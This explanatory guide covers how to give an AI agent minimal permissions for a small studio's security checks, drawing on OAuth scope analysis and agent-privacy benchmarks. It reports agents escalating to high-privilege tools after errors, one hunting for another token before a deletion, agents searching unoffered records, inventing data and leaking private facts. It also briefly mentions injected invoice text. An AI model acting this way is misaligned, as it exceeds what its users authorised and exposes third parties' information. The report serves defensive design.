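Someone who follows the advice not to share a password needs the bank to offer another way to grant access. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an open-banking rule that would have required banks to share account data, free of charge and through interfaces built for software, with third parties a consumer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

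In August 2026 the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. It had not published a final rule when National Law Review described the banks' October measures. The bureau is moving to lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees. For now, read-only connections depend largely on what each bank chooses to offer. The 2024 rule covered consumers, so reviving it would not necessarily help the studio.

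Where a connection is available, the owner may have to choose how long it lasts. Chase has been introducing a choice of six months, one year or "always", according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*. The shorter options limit how long a forgotten connection lasts, but the owner needs a reminder to renew it, or the agent's scheduled checks of the account will fail when it expires.

EU and UK law treat viewing a payment account and paying from it as separate services. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a company that retrieves information from a customer's payment accounts provides an account information service. One that starts payments from them provides a payment initiation service and needs a fuller authorisation. Banks must generally give both kinds of regulated company access to online payment accounts when the customer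 consents, and the company must identify itself to the bank. The bank therefore has a record of who connected, which it lacks when an agent uses the customer's password.

Liability also depends on how the agent gets access. If a customer denies authorising a payment made through a payment initiation service, the bank must normally refund her first and can then recover the money from the service if it was at fault. UK law extends much of this protection to businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, which would probably include a five-person studio. But these rules don't provide for an unregulated agent that logs in with the customer's password. A customer who is grossly negligent in protecting her login can be liable for the whole loss, and a bank might well argue that giving the password to such an agent was grossly negligent.

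### Standards for identifying agents

A bank could treat an agent differently from its user if it could reliably recognise the agent. Part of the technology for this has existed since 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, issued OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. It defines how a token can identify both the user and the party acting for her, so that a log can record "Muse, acting for the owner" instead of only the owner. The standard does not require services to use these fields. Another IETF group has been working on a way for automated programs to sign their web requests, so that a website can verify which company's program is calling.

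The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper argues that existing standards work reasonably well for an agent inside one organisation, but less well when agents cross between organisations or pass tasks to other agents. It favours explicit delegation over letting an agent impersonate its user. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could use existing standards to identify, authorise and audit software agents. Neither the paper nor the proposed project gives the studio a setting it can switch on at its bank.

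Meta is developing its own protocol, Poppy, to signal to companies that a personal agent is acting for a customer. The signal is useful only if others cannot fake it, and banks already worry about malicious bots that pose as legitimate agents. Agent makers also have a reason to hesitate, because while banks are turning agents away, an agent that identifies itself is easier to block than one that passes for the customer. National Law Review suggests that the revised open-banking rule could change this, because banks allowed to charge reasonable fees for access through their own interfaces would have an incentive to let agents in.

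## What is the smallest permission that lets the check run?

The usual rule for choosing an agent's permissions is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the rule in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, when many people commonly shared one large computer. Their main aim was to limit the damage from an accident or error.

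To follow the rule, the owner has to know which of two permissions is smaller. For some checks, including the studio's first one, neither permission is smaller than the other.

### From a task to a set of scopes

The owner, or whoever sets up the agent for her, can find the candidates in three steps.

1. List the operations the check needs. An operation is one kind of request, such as listing a mailbox's forwarding addresses.
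2. Look up the scopes that allow each operation. Many services publish them in their API reference, and often any one of several scopes will do.
3. Find the sets of scopes that cover every operation, and discard any set that she could reduce. She can reduce a set by dropping a scope it doesn't need, or by replacing a scope with one that allows less and still covers the task.

Access can be reduced by replacing a scope as well as by removing one. A token with full access to a mailbox may carry only one scope, so removing it would leave the check with no access, but a narrower scope might do the same job.

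Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives "allows less" an exact meaning. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s allows. The reach of a set of scopes F is everything that its members allow between them:

R(F) = the union of M(s) for every scope s in F

F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ R(F), meaning that F's reach includes every operation in the task. One sufficient set is smaller than another only if its reach lies inside the other's. A sufficient set is minimal if no sufficient set is smaller.

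Two sufficient sets may each allow something that the other does not. Neither is then smaller, and both can be minimal.

### The forwarding check in Gmail

To check forwarding, the agent needs to list the mailbox's forwarding addresses, read the setting that forwards all incoming mail, and list the filters. According to Google's reference, a filter can also forward the messages it matches to another address. An intruder who wanted only the studio's invoices might well use one, and a check of the main setting alone would miss it.

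Any one of four scopes allows the agent to list forwarding addresses, according to Google, and the same four allow it to read Google's auto-forwarding setting. Google describes them as follows:

- Full mail access: read, write, send and permanently delete all mail.
- gmail.modify: read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash.
- gmail.readonly: view messages and settings.
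- gmail.settings.basic: see and change settings and filters.

The owner can rule out the first two, because gmail.readonly is enough for the check and grants less access than either. Neither of the last two is smaller than the other, because gmail.readonly lets the agent read every message but change nothing, while gmail.settings.basic lets it edit the settings but read no mail. Google's descriptions suggest that either one also lets the agent list the filters, which the owner can confirm with a test run.

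An owner who worries about client confidentiality may prefer gmail.settings.basic. However, Google says this scope also allows the agent to create filters, which can take messages out of the inbox or forward them, so the agent could create the kind of rule it is supposed to catch. It could not add a new forwarding address or switch on auto-forwarding, because Google requires another scope, gmail.settings.sharing, for both. Google also reserves switching on auto-forwarding for service accounts with authority over the whole domain. A new filter could therefore probably forward mail only to a forwarding address the mailbox already has, such as the accountant's, but it could still hide a warning from the bank.

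A scope that only read settings would be smaller than both, but Google doesn't list one. The gmail.metadata scope, which hides the text of messages, doesn't allow this check. Google's sensitivity labels don't help in choosing among the four scopes that do, because Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts permission to delete the whole mailbox in the same category as permission to look at it.

### The administrator's log as another route

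Google Workspace administrators can find new forwarding rules without opening a mailbox. Google's *User Accounts Audit Activity Events* lists a log entry for when somebody turns on forwarding to an address outside the organisation's domain. The entry includes the destination address, which is nearly all the owner's rule requires. The scope for reading this log, admin.reports.audit.readonly, doesn't allow access to message text or changes to settings.

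It also covers all five mailboxes with one token. A Gmail token covers only the mail of the person who authorizes it, so the Gmail route would need five consents or a service account that can act as everybody.

The log scope therefore avoids both of the Gmail scopes' drawbacks, but it gives broad access to records of all four employees' sign-ins, file activity and administrative changes. The log also records changes instead of current settings, so a rule added before the log begins will not appear. Google's description of the entry does not make clear whether a forwarding filter produces one.

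The names of log entries can also change. According to Tracecat, which makes security automation software, Google is renaming some log events and will return only the new names after August 2026. If the forwarding event is among them, a weekly check for the old name would always find nothing, and the owner would assume there was no problem.

The log is still probably the best place for the studio to start. The owner should first check the forwarding settings and filters of all five mailboxes by hand, so she knows what is already there. She should then add a harmless forwarding rule and forwarding filter, and see whether the agent reports both. If it misses the filter, she can accept the gap or grant one of the Gmail scopes as well.

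The log helps because the owner wanted to know about new forwarding, and the check can find that by reading the log instead of listing the current rules. When every scope for an operation grants more access than the check needs, it is worth looking for a different operation that provides the same information.

### The other five checks

The same procedure gives a starting point for the rest of the list. The fifth check takes up two rows because it covers expiring domains and failed backups, which need different permissions. The first three rows use Google's scope names. The others describe what to look for, because cloud hosts divide up their permissions differently.

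| Check | Narrowest permission likely to work | What else it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| New third-party apps | admin.reports.audit.readonly | Everyone's logged activity |
| Publicly shared files | drive.metadata.readonly, for each user's files | Names, owners and sharing settings of files that are not public |
| New administrators, or disabled two-factor login | admin.directory.user.readonly | Every user's profile, including contact details |
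| Unusual bills | A billing-viewer role at the cloud host | Past invoices and usage |
| Expiring domains | None; the agent looks up public records | Nothing private |
| Failed backups | Permission to list backups, without opening, restoring or deleting them | Names, dates and sizes of all backups |

The check for new apps can use the same token as the forwarding check, because Google's audit logs also record which third-party apps users have authorised and which scopes they granted.

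The domain check needs no login, because most domain registries publish expiry dates through a free lookup service called RDAP. This keeps the agent out of the registrar's website, where it could change something by mistake. RDAP does not show whether automatic renewal is on or whether the registrar has a working payment card, and some country registries do not publish the expiry date. The owner can check those things herself once a year.

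The cloud host may be the hardest case. Many of the narrower tokens at Railway, the host in the PocketOS deletion, limited where a program could act but not what it could do there. If the studio's host offers nothing better, the owner should use the host's billing alerts and backup notices and give the agent no key. None of the six checks, as she defined them, needs the payments account, so the agent should have no access to that either.

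If one agent has all of these permissions, the run that looks for public files also has access to the staff directory and the sign-in records. Separate tasks with separate tokens avoid this, but they take longer to set up and use more of the plan's task limit.

### How often is there no single smallest permission?

To find out how common the studio's problem is, Xu used Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which scopes allow which operations. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations in 517 APIs. Microsoft's cover Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 and related services, with 919 permissions and 22,305 entries linking operations to permissions. In this part of the study, which used no AI model, Xu generated tasks by grouping operations on the same kind of item and then computed every minimal set of permissions for each task.

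On Graph, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no unique minimum, depending on the type of access. The highest rate comes from only 24 tasks, but the other two were similar, at 30.7% of 450 tasks and 29.8% of 493. On Google, the rate was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer-grained scopes. But Gmail is one of the more complicated Google services, with up to seven scopes that cannot be ranked against one another.

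One of Xu's examples concerns BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large sets of data. Two scopes are minimal for reading the details of a BigQuery project. The bigquery scope allows 286 operations across 10 services, and by Xu's count 144 of them change something. The cloud-platform.read-only scope allows 565 operations across 27 services, but only 61 of them change something. The counts of changes are approximate because Xu infers them mainly from the type of web request, which may explain why a read-only scope appears to allow any. The choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about leaks, which favours bigquery, or damage, which favours cloud-platform.read-only.

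The gap between two minimal choices can be much larger. Editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel can be done with a permission that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the narrowest minimal choice allows 248 operations and the widest allows 12,247. These cases are extreme. The widest choice typically allowed twice as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and a little over three times as many on Graph.

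Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but an owner who uses these levels to compare two permissions will often learn nothing. In the two main types of access, 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs that cannot be ranked have the same level. For example, Directory.ReadWrite.All and DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All are both at level 4, though in one type of access the first reaches 355 operations and the second reaches 11. About 61% of the pairs that do have a correct order are also tied, so the scale's main weakness is that it has only four levels.

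A more detailed rating would not remove the problem, because one choice can carry less of one kind of risk and more of another. Xu scored each minimal choice by the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether any of them are administrative. Two of these measures ranked the choices in opposite orders for 28.7% of the unrankable Google pairs, and for 15.7% and 23.4% of the pairs in the two main types of Graph access.

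The percentages describe published tables, not the work that agents do. Xu built the tasks from those tables, and there are no public records of real agents' tasks to show how often owners meet this problem. The tables also leave out limits on particular items, such as a permission that covers only one folder. Counting operations gives each one the same weight, although deleting a mailbox is far worse than renaming a label. The counts can help the owner notice that one permission reaches much further than another, but she still has to look at the operations themselves.

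### Can software choose for her?

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that works out which permissions, or scopes, an agent's plan needs and asks the user to approve them. It covers ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The program gives each scope a score, normally the number of operations the scope allows. It then looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total score that still allows every operation in the plan.

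The program should choose scopes for all the operations together, because picking the narrowest scope for each one separately can request more scopes than necessary. Suppose scope P allows the first of two operations, and a broader scope, Q, allows both. Choosing separately gives P for the first operation and Q for the second, although Q alone would be enough. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch of its permissions, so this can easily happen.

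The MiniScope paper also tested AI models on choosing permissions from the plan and the table of scopes. Models from major AI companies matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and open-source models did so 20–34% of the time. On tasks that spanned several services, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 12% more operations than MiniScope's, while the choices of Qwen 3, an open-source model, allowed more than twice as many as MiniScope's. An ordinary program is better suited to this job, because the tables already contain the answer and MiniScope's program added only 1–6% to the running time.

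MiniScope is less useful when there are two minimal permissions. For the forwarding check, it would pick whichever Gmail scope allows fewer operations, whether they read clients' emails or rewrite filters. Xu recommends that such programs show the user the alternatives, which seems right because the choice depends on which risk the user would rather take.

Xu also tested how six leading AI models make this choice. In the main test, each model saw permissions that were all sufficient for a task, some minimal and some larger, and was told to choose the one that granted the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, the models picked a minimal permission 99.0% of the time, but one that was smallest on all four risk measures only 66.7% of the time. The 66.7% figure may understate their skill, because in some cases no option may have been smallest on all four. In 22.1% of decisions, however,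 another option did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, which is clearer evidence of a problem. The chosen permission could still be minimal in these cases, because one permission can score lower than another on all four measures without its operations being a subset of the other's.

In another test, with 1,176 decisions, every option was minimal. The models chose the narrowest one 54.6% of the time when they knew only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when Xu told them how many operations each permission allowed. An owner who asks an AI model for advice on scopes should therefore paste in the service's own list of what each scope allows. The models in this test chose from a fixed list, and a model that has to write its own request can also name a scope that does not exist or ask for too little.

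### What agents do with permissions they don't need

An agent with more permissions than a task requires may leave the extra ones unused. Two tests of whether agents do this gave discouraging results, although neither is quite as bad as its headline figures suggest.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. It used "skills", which are written guides to how an agent should do a type of job and what it may do along the way. In the first part, a model read a request and picked one of 20 skills, several of which might work. In the second part, it received a skill and picked the tools for the job from a longer list. Failure rates were 35.5–52.7% for skills and 45.2–66.6% for tools. In most failures, the model chose a broader skill or tool than necessary. The rest were empty or unusable answers.

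When a broader tool let the model leave out details such as a folder name, the failure rate for tools rose to 75.0–97.8%. On the most clearly worded requests, models failed to pick the right skill only 3.3–16.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues scored tools strictly, counting any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even if it was no more powerful than the tools inside it. A model that added one harmless search would have failed. The models only named tools without using them, and in the skills part nobody told them to prefer narrow permissions. This probably explains much of the contrast with Xu's 99.0%. Models can usually recognise an unnecessarily large permission when asked, but they often don't look for one unprompted.

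*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a tool fails. Its test, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks. Each offers three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the job. When a model tried a low-privilege tool, it received a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. The model could then retry, switch to another low-privilege tool or move up to a more powerful one.

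Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but even models with low rates were more likely to use high-privilege tools unnecessarily after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two.

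These simulations include errors on purpose, so the percentages are a poor guide to routine runs. But a scheduled agent will sometimes find a service down when nobody is there to tell it to wait. The PocketOS agent faced a similar obstacle when it found mismatched credentials and went looking for another token.

Yang and colleagues found that telling models to prefer low privileges and to retry first helped, but less so once tools began to fail. General safety training barely changed one model's rate and raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this habit worked better, cutting a small Qwen model's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. The owner cannot retrain her agent, but she can leave the high-privilege tools out of its connectors and the extra scopes out of its token. The agent then has no higher privileges to use, unless it can reach other keys.

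### What connectors and apps ask for

The company that makes a ready-made connector decides which scopes to request, and the owner accepts or refuses the request.

Zhu and colleagues found that six of nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested more access than their advertised features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when it needed 32, and its Calendar connector requested 12 when it needed 5. Both could change or delete items, although ChatGPT's interface described them as read-only. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested no more than they needed, but its Google Drive connector included an optional permission to change and delete files. These findings date from December 2025, and both companies have since changed their products. The owner should therefore rely on the permissions listed on the current consent page, not on the connector's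 description of its features.

The problem is wider than AI products. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, collected more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365 but found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They sorted these into 24 groups by purpose, such as file management or e-learning, and used three statistical methods to identify apps with unusual permissions for their group. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%.

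Some of the requests are hard to justify. Vacation Tracker, which manages staff holidays, could edit every employee's calendar and asked to change their mailbox settings. Officely, which books desks, could delete chat messages across the organisation. The project-management app monday.com could change how every user proves their identity at login.

An unusual permission does not prove misuse, and Longo and colleagues did not observe what the apps did with their access. They examined eight of the flagged apps by hand and concluded that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions clearly support this for only four. One of the others, Brochesia, stood out because it used permissions limited to a single team, which is good practice but rare. The method can also miss an excessive permission if it is common within a group of apps. HubSpot and Applauz, which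 the study grouped with notification apps, asked to read Teams conversations, but this looked normal because many other apps in the group did too.

The studio's owner can apply the same idea without the statistics. Before connecting an app, she can compare its consent page with those of two or three competitors and ask the maker about any permission that only this app requests. Google's consent page sometimes lets her untick individual permissions. If the app requires all of them, she can choose not to use it.

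*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways to limit an agent more finely than scopes do, including restricting which tools it can see, which files or recipients a request may name, and how much data comes back to the model. These limits help when a service's scopes are too broad, but they often depend on the agent maker's software, and each one can block a legitimate check. The paper recommends counting these false refusals, and the work they cause for users, along with the attacks a system prevents.

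### Permissions that pile up

Suppose the owner sets the permissions correctly in January. In March she asks the same agent to draft replies to clients, and the connector requests permission to write email. In May she stops using the drafts, but the permission stays, so the forwarding check still runs every Monday with a token that can write to clients. Each of her decisions was reasonable when she made it, but nobody decided to give the audit this permission.

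*CreepScope* (2026), a paper on the access that agents keep after using it, treats authorising each request and keeping least privilege over time as "different properties". In the studio's case, Gmail would check the token correctly on every request, but those checks wouldn't detect that the owner no longer needed the permission.

Requesting permissions step by step seems to add few unnecessary ones within a single job. Xu simulated 23,448 multi-step jobs on Google's services in which an agent took the narrowest available permission at each step. In 98.8–99.5% of them, the agent ended up with the smallest set of permissions that covered the whole job. Permissions pile up mainly because nobody removes them when the job ends.

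MiniScope lets the user grant a permission for one use, one session or permanently, and discards session permissions when the session ends. A check that runs every Monday cannot wait for approval each time, so its few read-only permissions have to be permanent. Any other permission, including write access for a repair, should be temporary.

An expiry date ends the agent's access even if the owner forgets to revoke it. The hourly expiry of Google's access tokens doesn't do this, because the agent can use its refresh token to get new ones. The limit has to apply to the connection itself, like the six-month and one-year options at Chase, or to an API key if the host can issue one with an end date. The owner should set a reminder for a week before the expiry date to check whether the agent still needs access before renewing it.

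Connections that several products share are easier to overlook. An account that the owner connected for ordinary chats may also be available to the same company's scheduled tasks and always-on agents. Google's sign-in system lets a developer combine the permissions the owner has granted to different apps in the same project, so a token for one app can include permissions she approved for another. Revoking that token removes all of those permissions, which can stop a product she still uses. Before she connects or disconnects an account, she should find out which of the company's products rely on the connection.

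A review every three months would suit a studio of this size. The owner opens the list of connected apps in her Google Account and the list of keys at the cloud host, and names the check that needs each permission. If she can't name one, she revokes the permission and runs the agent's tasks by hand to see whether anything fails. Some connectors don't let her remove a single permission, so she has to disconnect the service and reconnect it with fewer permissions.

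The agent can help between reviews by including its own connection in its check for new third-party apps. When somebody approves more scopes for the agent, Google's log records the grant, and the owner's rule should treat it like a grant to any other app. She should still do the quarterly review herself, because an agent that has gained too much access should not be the only check on that access.

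## How can an agent check an account without reading what is in it?

To find publicly shared files, the studio's agent needs to know who can open each file, but not what the files contain. How much it learns about the contents anyway depends on what its token can read, what the program that calls Google fetches, and what ends up in the model's context.

A service may have permission to read far more than it does read. Email Meter, which sells statistics about companies' email, asks Microsoft 365 customers for permission to read whole messages. It says its systems never read, process or store bodies or attachments, and that a narrower permission would leave out details it needs, such as whether a message was sent or received. Even if that is true, anyone who stole the access token could read everything in the messages. For Gmail, Email Meter lists a permission that doesn't cover bodies or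 attachments.

### Permissions that leave out the content

Several services offer permissions that cover only metadata, which is information about an item, such as its sender, date, size or sharing status, but not its content. These services refuse requests for anything more. A developer who requested a whole message from Gmail got the error "Metadata scope doesn't allow format FULL", which he posted in *GetMessage issue using gmail api* (2021).

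The table includes three ready-made sets of permissions from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud host, in case the studio's backups are there.

| Permission | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, including sender, recipients, date and subject | Bodies and attachments |
| Microsoft 365: Mail.ReadBasic | Sender, time, subject and a link to the message | Bodies, previews, attachments and some extra properties |
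| Google Drive: drive.metadata.readonly | File names, owners, dates, labels and sharing settings | The contents of files |
| Google Calendar: calendar.freebusy | When each busy period starts and ends | Titles, guests, places and descriptions |
| AWS: ViewOnlyAccess | Lists of resources, with basic facts about each | Most stored data |
| AWS: SecurityAudit | Security settings, such as who may open a storage area | Most stored data |
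| AWS: ReadOnlyAccess | Settings, and much of the stored data too | Permission to change things |

An agent with AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy could copy the studio's backups, because AWS counts downloading a file as reading it. ViewOnlyAccess is closer to what the backup check needs. Even settings can hold secrets, such as when a developer has typed a password into a server's start-up script.

Neither of the two mail permissions allows searching. Microsoft's description of Mail.ReadBasic, which Khalili (2021) quotes in *Count unread emails with mail.readbasic permission?*, excludes search. Google blocks Gmail's search parameter for apps that hold only gmail.metadata, but those apps can still list messages by label. The owner could therefore have Gmail label every failure notice from her cloud host, and the agent could look for new messages with that label. The agent's token would still cover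 the headers of the whole mailbox, so the label limits only what the agent fetches.

In Drive, the ordinary file record omits the list of people with access if the file is on a shared drive, which belongs to the organisation instead of one person. The agent has to request that list separately, or its check for public files may miss some on shared drives.

Metadata can be sensitive too. A subject line such as "Your biopsy results" reveals most of the message, and the name of a logo file can reveal a client's unannounced merger. Google classifies the gmail.metadata scope as restricted, as it does full access to a mailbox.

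*Capable but Careless* (2026) gives an example from a test calendar. The user asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to prepare a Saturday schedule so that Sam, who lived in the same household, could plan a car route. One entry among the shopping trips named Maya, a fertility clinic and the procedure she was having. The agent's message to Sam revealed the appointment. Free/busy access would have kept Maya's appointment private, but it would also have hidden the stops Sam needed to know about.

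### Do agents take only the data they need?

Data minimisation is the rule that a program should collect, use and share only the personal data its task requires. An agent with a broad access token could still follow this rule by requesting only the data it needs. Researchers have tested whether agents do this when they fetch data and when they pass it on.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,182 tasks that an agent could complete without seeing certain private facts. In one, the agent needed two blood-test results and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a home address and national identity number. The ten agents tested fetched data they didn't need in 7–52% of tasks, depending on the agent. Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched more unneeded data. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most tasks and over-fetched most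 often, but GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many and over-fetched in only 21%.

Other tests measure what agents disclose. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab. Each task came with a chat, email thread or note that mixed useful information with irrelevant private facts. One agent had to comment on a colleague's code and mentioned that another colleague would soon be away. Agents built on three GPT-4 models leaked a private fact in 25–46% of tasks, compared with 10–12% in the main results for Llama and Claude models.

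Long pieces of writing were the most common source of leaks. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The studio's alerts should therefore have a fixed, short format.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models seem more careful about privacy when asked about it than when acting. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake, because the "privacy" scores it lists for the agents match the task-completion scores in the main results. Using the privacy scores from the main results instead, GPT-4o still scores much higher when questioned than when acting (92% against 64%), but the Llama models score slightly lower.

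Newer models still leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks. In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. GPT-6 Astra leaked on 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the agent software. The studio should expect much lower rates in ordinary use, because the test included only tasks on which another agent had already leaked.

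Two of their other findings apply more directly to a weekly audit. First, repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4–19 percentage points. Second, the agents protected obviously sensitive data best, leaking on average 17.1% of credit-card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. So an owner who checks only that her agent hides card numbers will miss the more likely leaks.

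### What instructions can and cannot do

Telling the agent to respect privacy worked fairly well in AgentDAM. Instructions that listed the sensitive categories and gave worked examples cut leaks to 6–18%, though task completion fell by 2–6 percentage points. In PrivacyPeek, a prompt that also listed categories reduced over-fetching by a quarter to two-fifths.

In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a smaller effect. They tested five models on 389 tasks in real email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. The agents disclosed a protected fact in 46.8% of tasks without a privacy instruction and in 43.0% with a general one. A second model that checked each outgoing message, and could make parts of it less specific or block them, cut leaks to 17.8% and left the agents about as helpful as before. AI models judged all these results, and Wang and Zhang had not yet compared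 those judgements with human ones.

But the agent's model received 74.2% of the protected facts in runs with the checker, compared with 79.2% in runs without protection. A filter on outgoing messages can protect the studio's clients from an embarrassing email, but it does little to keep their information away from the AI company.

An agent that lacks data may also look for it elsewhere. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents a summary that lacked one item a form required, such as an order number. The agents often searched other records that they could reach but the user hadn't offered them. Some submitted private details they had found, including other people's. Others made up an email address. When the instructions named the permitted sources and told the agents to leave unavailable fields blank, the agents completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed something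 unauthorised in 77% of those. Checking each field just before submission removed over 96% of the disclosures.

The websites in the main GapLeak tests encouraged over-sharing, which the studio's own accounts won't do. But an agent given a short table and a Drive connector may well open the files to fill in what the table leaves out, so it should have the table without the connector.

### A small program that does the fetching

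*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three obstacles to data minimisation: working out what data a request in ordinary language requires, keeping unneeded data out of the model's context, and limiting tools' permissions when nobody knows the requirements in advance. A weekly check avoids much of this difficulty because the owner knows which fields the check needs and can write a small program that fetches the same fields each time.

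For the public-file check, the program would work like this:

1. It holds the Drive token, with the drive.metadata.readonly scope. The model never has the token.
2. It asks Drive for files that anyone can open, using Drive's search by visibility, so it doesn't collect records of private files.
3. It asks for named fields only. Drive lets a program list the fields it wants and leaves the others out of the reply.
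4. It replaces names and addresses with general descriptions and numbers each file.
5. It sends the resulting table to the model and asks which rows break the owner's rule.
6. It matches the row numbers in the model's answer to the real files and prepares the alert.

Suppose a designer has left one client draft public on a Friday afternoon.

| Field | In Drive | Does the program fetch it? | What the model receives |
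|---|---|---|---|
| Link | A working link to the file | Yes | Row 3 |
| Name | Halden-Orr merger logo, draft 4.pdf | Yes | PDF |
| Folder | Clients/Halden | Yes | Client work |
| Owner | Priya's email address | Yes | Staff member B |
| Sharing | Anyone with the link can view | Yes | Public, view only |
| Last changed | 4 December 2026, 17:42 | Yes | 4 December 2026 |
| Other people with access | Two addresses at the client's firm | No | Nothing |
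| Contents | The logo | No | Nothing |

The program masks the link because a copy in a log or chat would give more people the access that the check is meant to remove.

Each layer protects against a different failure. If the program has a bug and requests too much, the token still prevents it from downloading the logo. If someone steals the token, the masking does not help, and the thief can list the names of all the files the token covers. If someone obtains the model's records, they learn that a client PDF was public in December but not whose it was.

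Masking has two drawbacks. The model can't distinguish a file called "passwords.txt" from a less urgent one, such as a poster, so the owner may want the program to flag names containing words such as "password" or "contract". Masking is also weak protection against people who know the studio, because they could probably guess which of the five staff is "Staff member B".

A table this simple may not need a model. If the rule is to report every public file outside the portfolio folder, the program can apply it alone, and no AI company receives any data. A model is useful when applying the rule takes some judgement, such as allowing trade-show handouts to stay public until the show is over.

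A programming agent can write the program for the owner using invented records, without access to the studio's account. Before relying on it, she should create a harmless public file with an unusual word in its name, run the check, and search the text sent to the model for that word, which will appear only if the masking has failed.

### Checks that need the content

Some tasks require reading the content. If a thief has taken over a supplier's mailbox, a fraudulent invoice may come from the supplier's real address and differ from last month's only in the bank account number. That number is in the message or its attachment, so metadata won't reveal the change. An agent also has to read the content to judge whether a contract has unusual terms or a client's complaint is urgent.

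The owner can still limit how much the agent reads. A program can be set to fetch only messages labelled "Invoices", but Gmail has no scope for a single label, so a gmail.readonly token covers the whole mailbox. A separate mailbox gives a firmer limit. If suppliers send invoices to an address with its own account, a token for that account gives access to nothing else.

In Drive, the owner can create a separate user account for the agent and give it view-only access to one folder. The agent can then read that folder and anything else the studio shares with everyone. Drive also has a scope, drive.file, that covers only files and folders the user has opened or created with a particular app, according to Google's descriptions in *How to limit the scope to access Google Drive*. This scope suits an invoice reader because the owner can choose the files, but it would not work for the public-file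 check, which has to find files that nobody thought to choose.

Filtering also helps with invoices. The program can take the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from each invoice, compare the account number with the one on file, and pass on only "account number changed" if they differ. Invoices come in many layouts, so the program may need a model to find the number. That model should have no tools and no access to other mail, partly because an invoice can contain text written to mislead it, which the next section covers.

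An agent can also reveal content when it calls another service. In a small test of three models on 20 tasks, *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that 81–88% of tool calls included at least one unnecessary piece of personal data. Even with a privacy instruction, the best model still included unnecessary personal data in over a third of its calls. An invoice checker that looks up a supplier's address on the web should send only the supplier's name, not the whole invoice.

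### Other people's information

The studio's mailbox holds information about clients, suppliers and job applicants, none of whom agreed to let the agent see it. Amanda Williamson of the consultancy Deloitte told the NZ Herald that people who give an agent full access to their inbox are also deciding for everyone who might write to them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why those people have a stake even if the information never becomes public. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. Researchers who use the theory describe a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for passing it on.

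Suppose a client emails Priya that she is having surgery and needs her brochure a week early. The client expects Priya, and perhaps the person who schedules the work, to know about the surgery. If the agent mentions it in an alert to the studio's group chat, other people will learn about it too, and the client could reasonably object. An alert saying only that the deadline had moved would be fine.

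One objection is that Google's spam filter already processes every message and few correspondents mind. A defender of the theory can reply that people expect spam filtering, and that a filter doesn't send colleagues messages about what it found. But the theory is less useful where expectations are unsettled, and expectations about agents may change quickly as more people use them.

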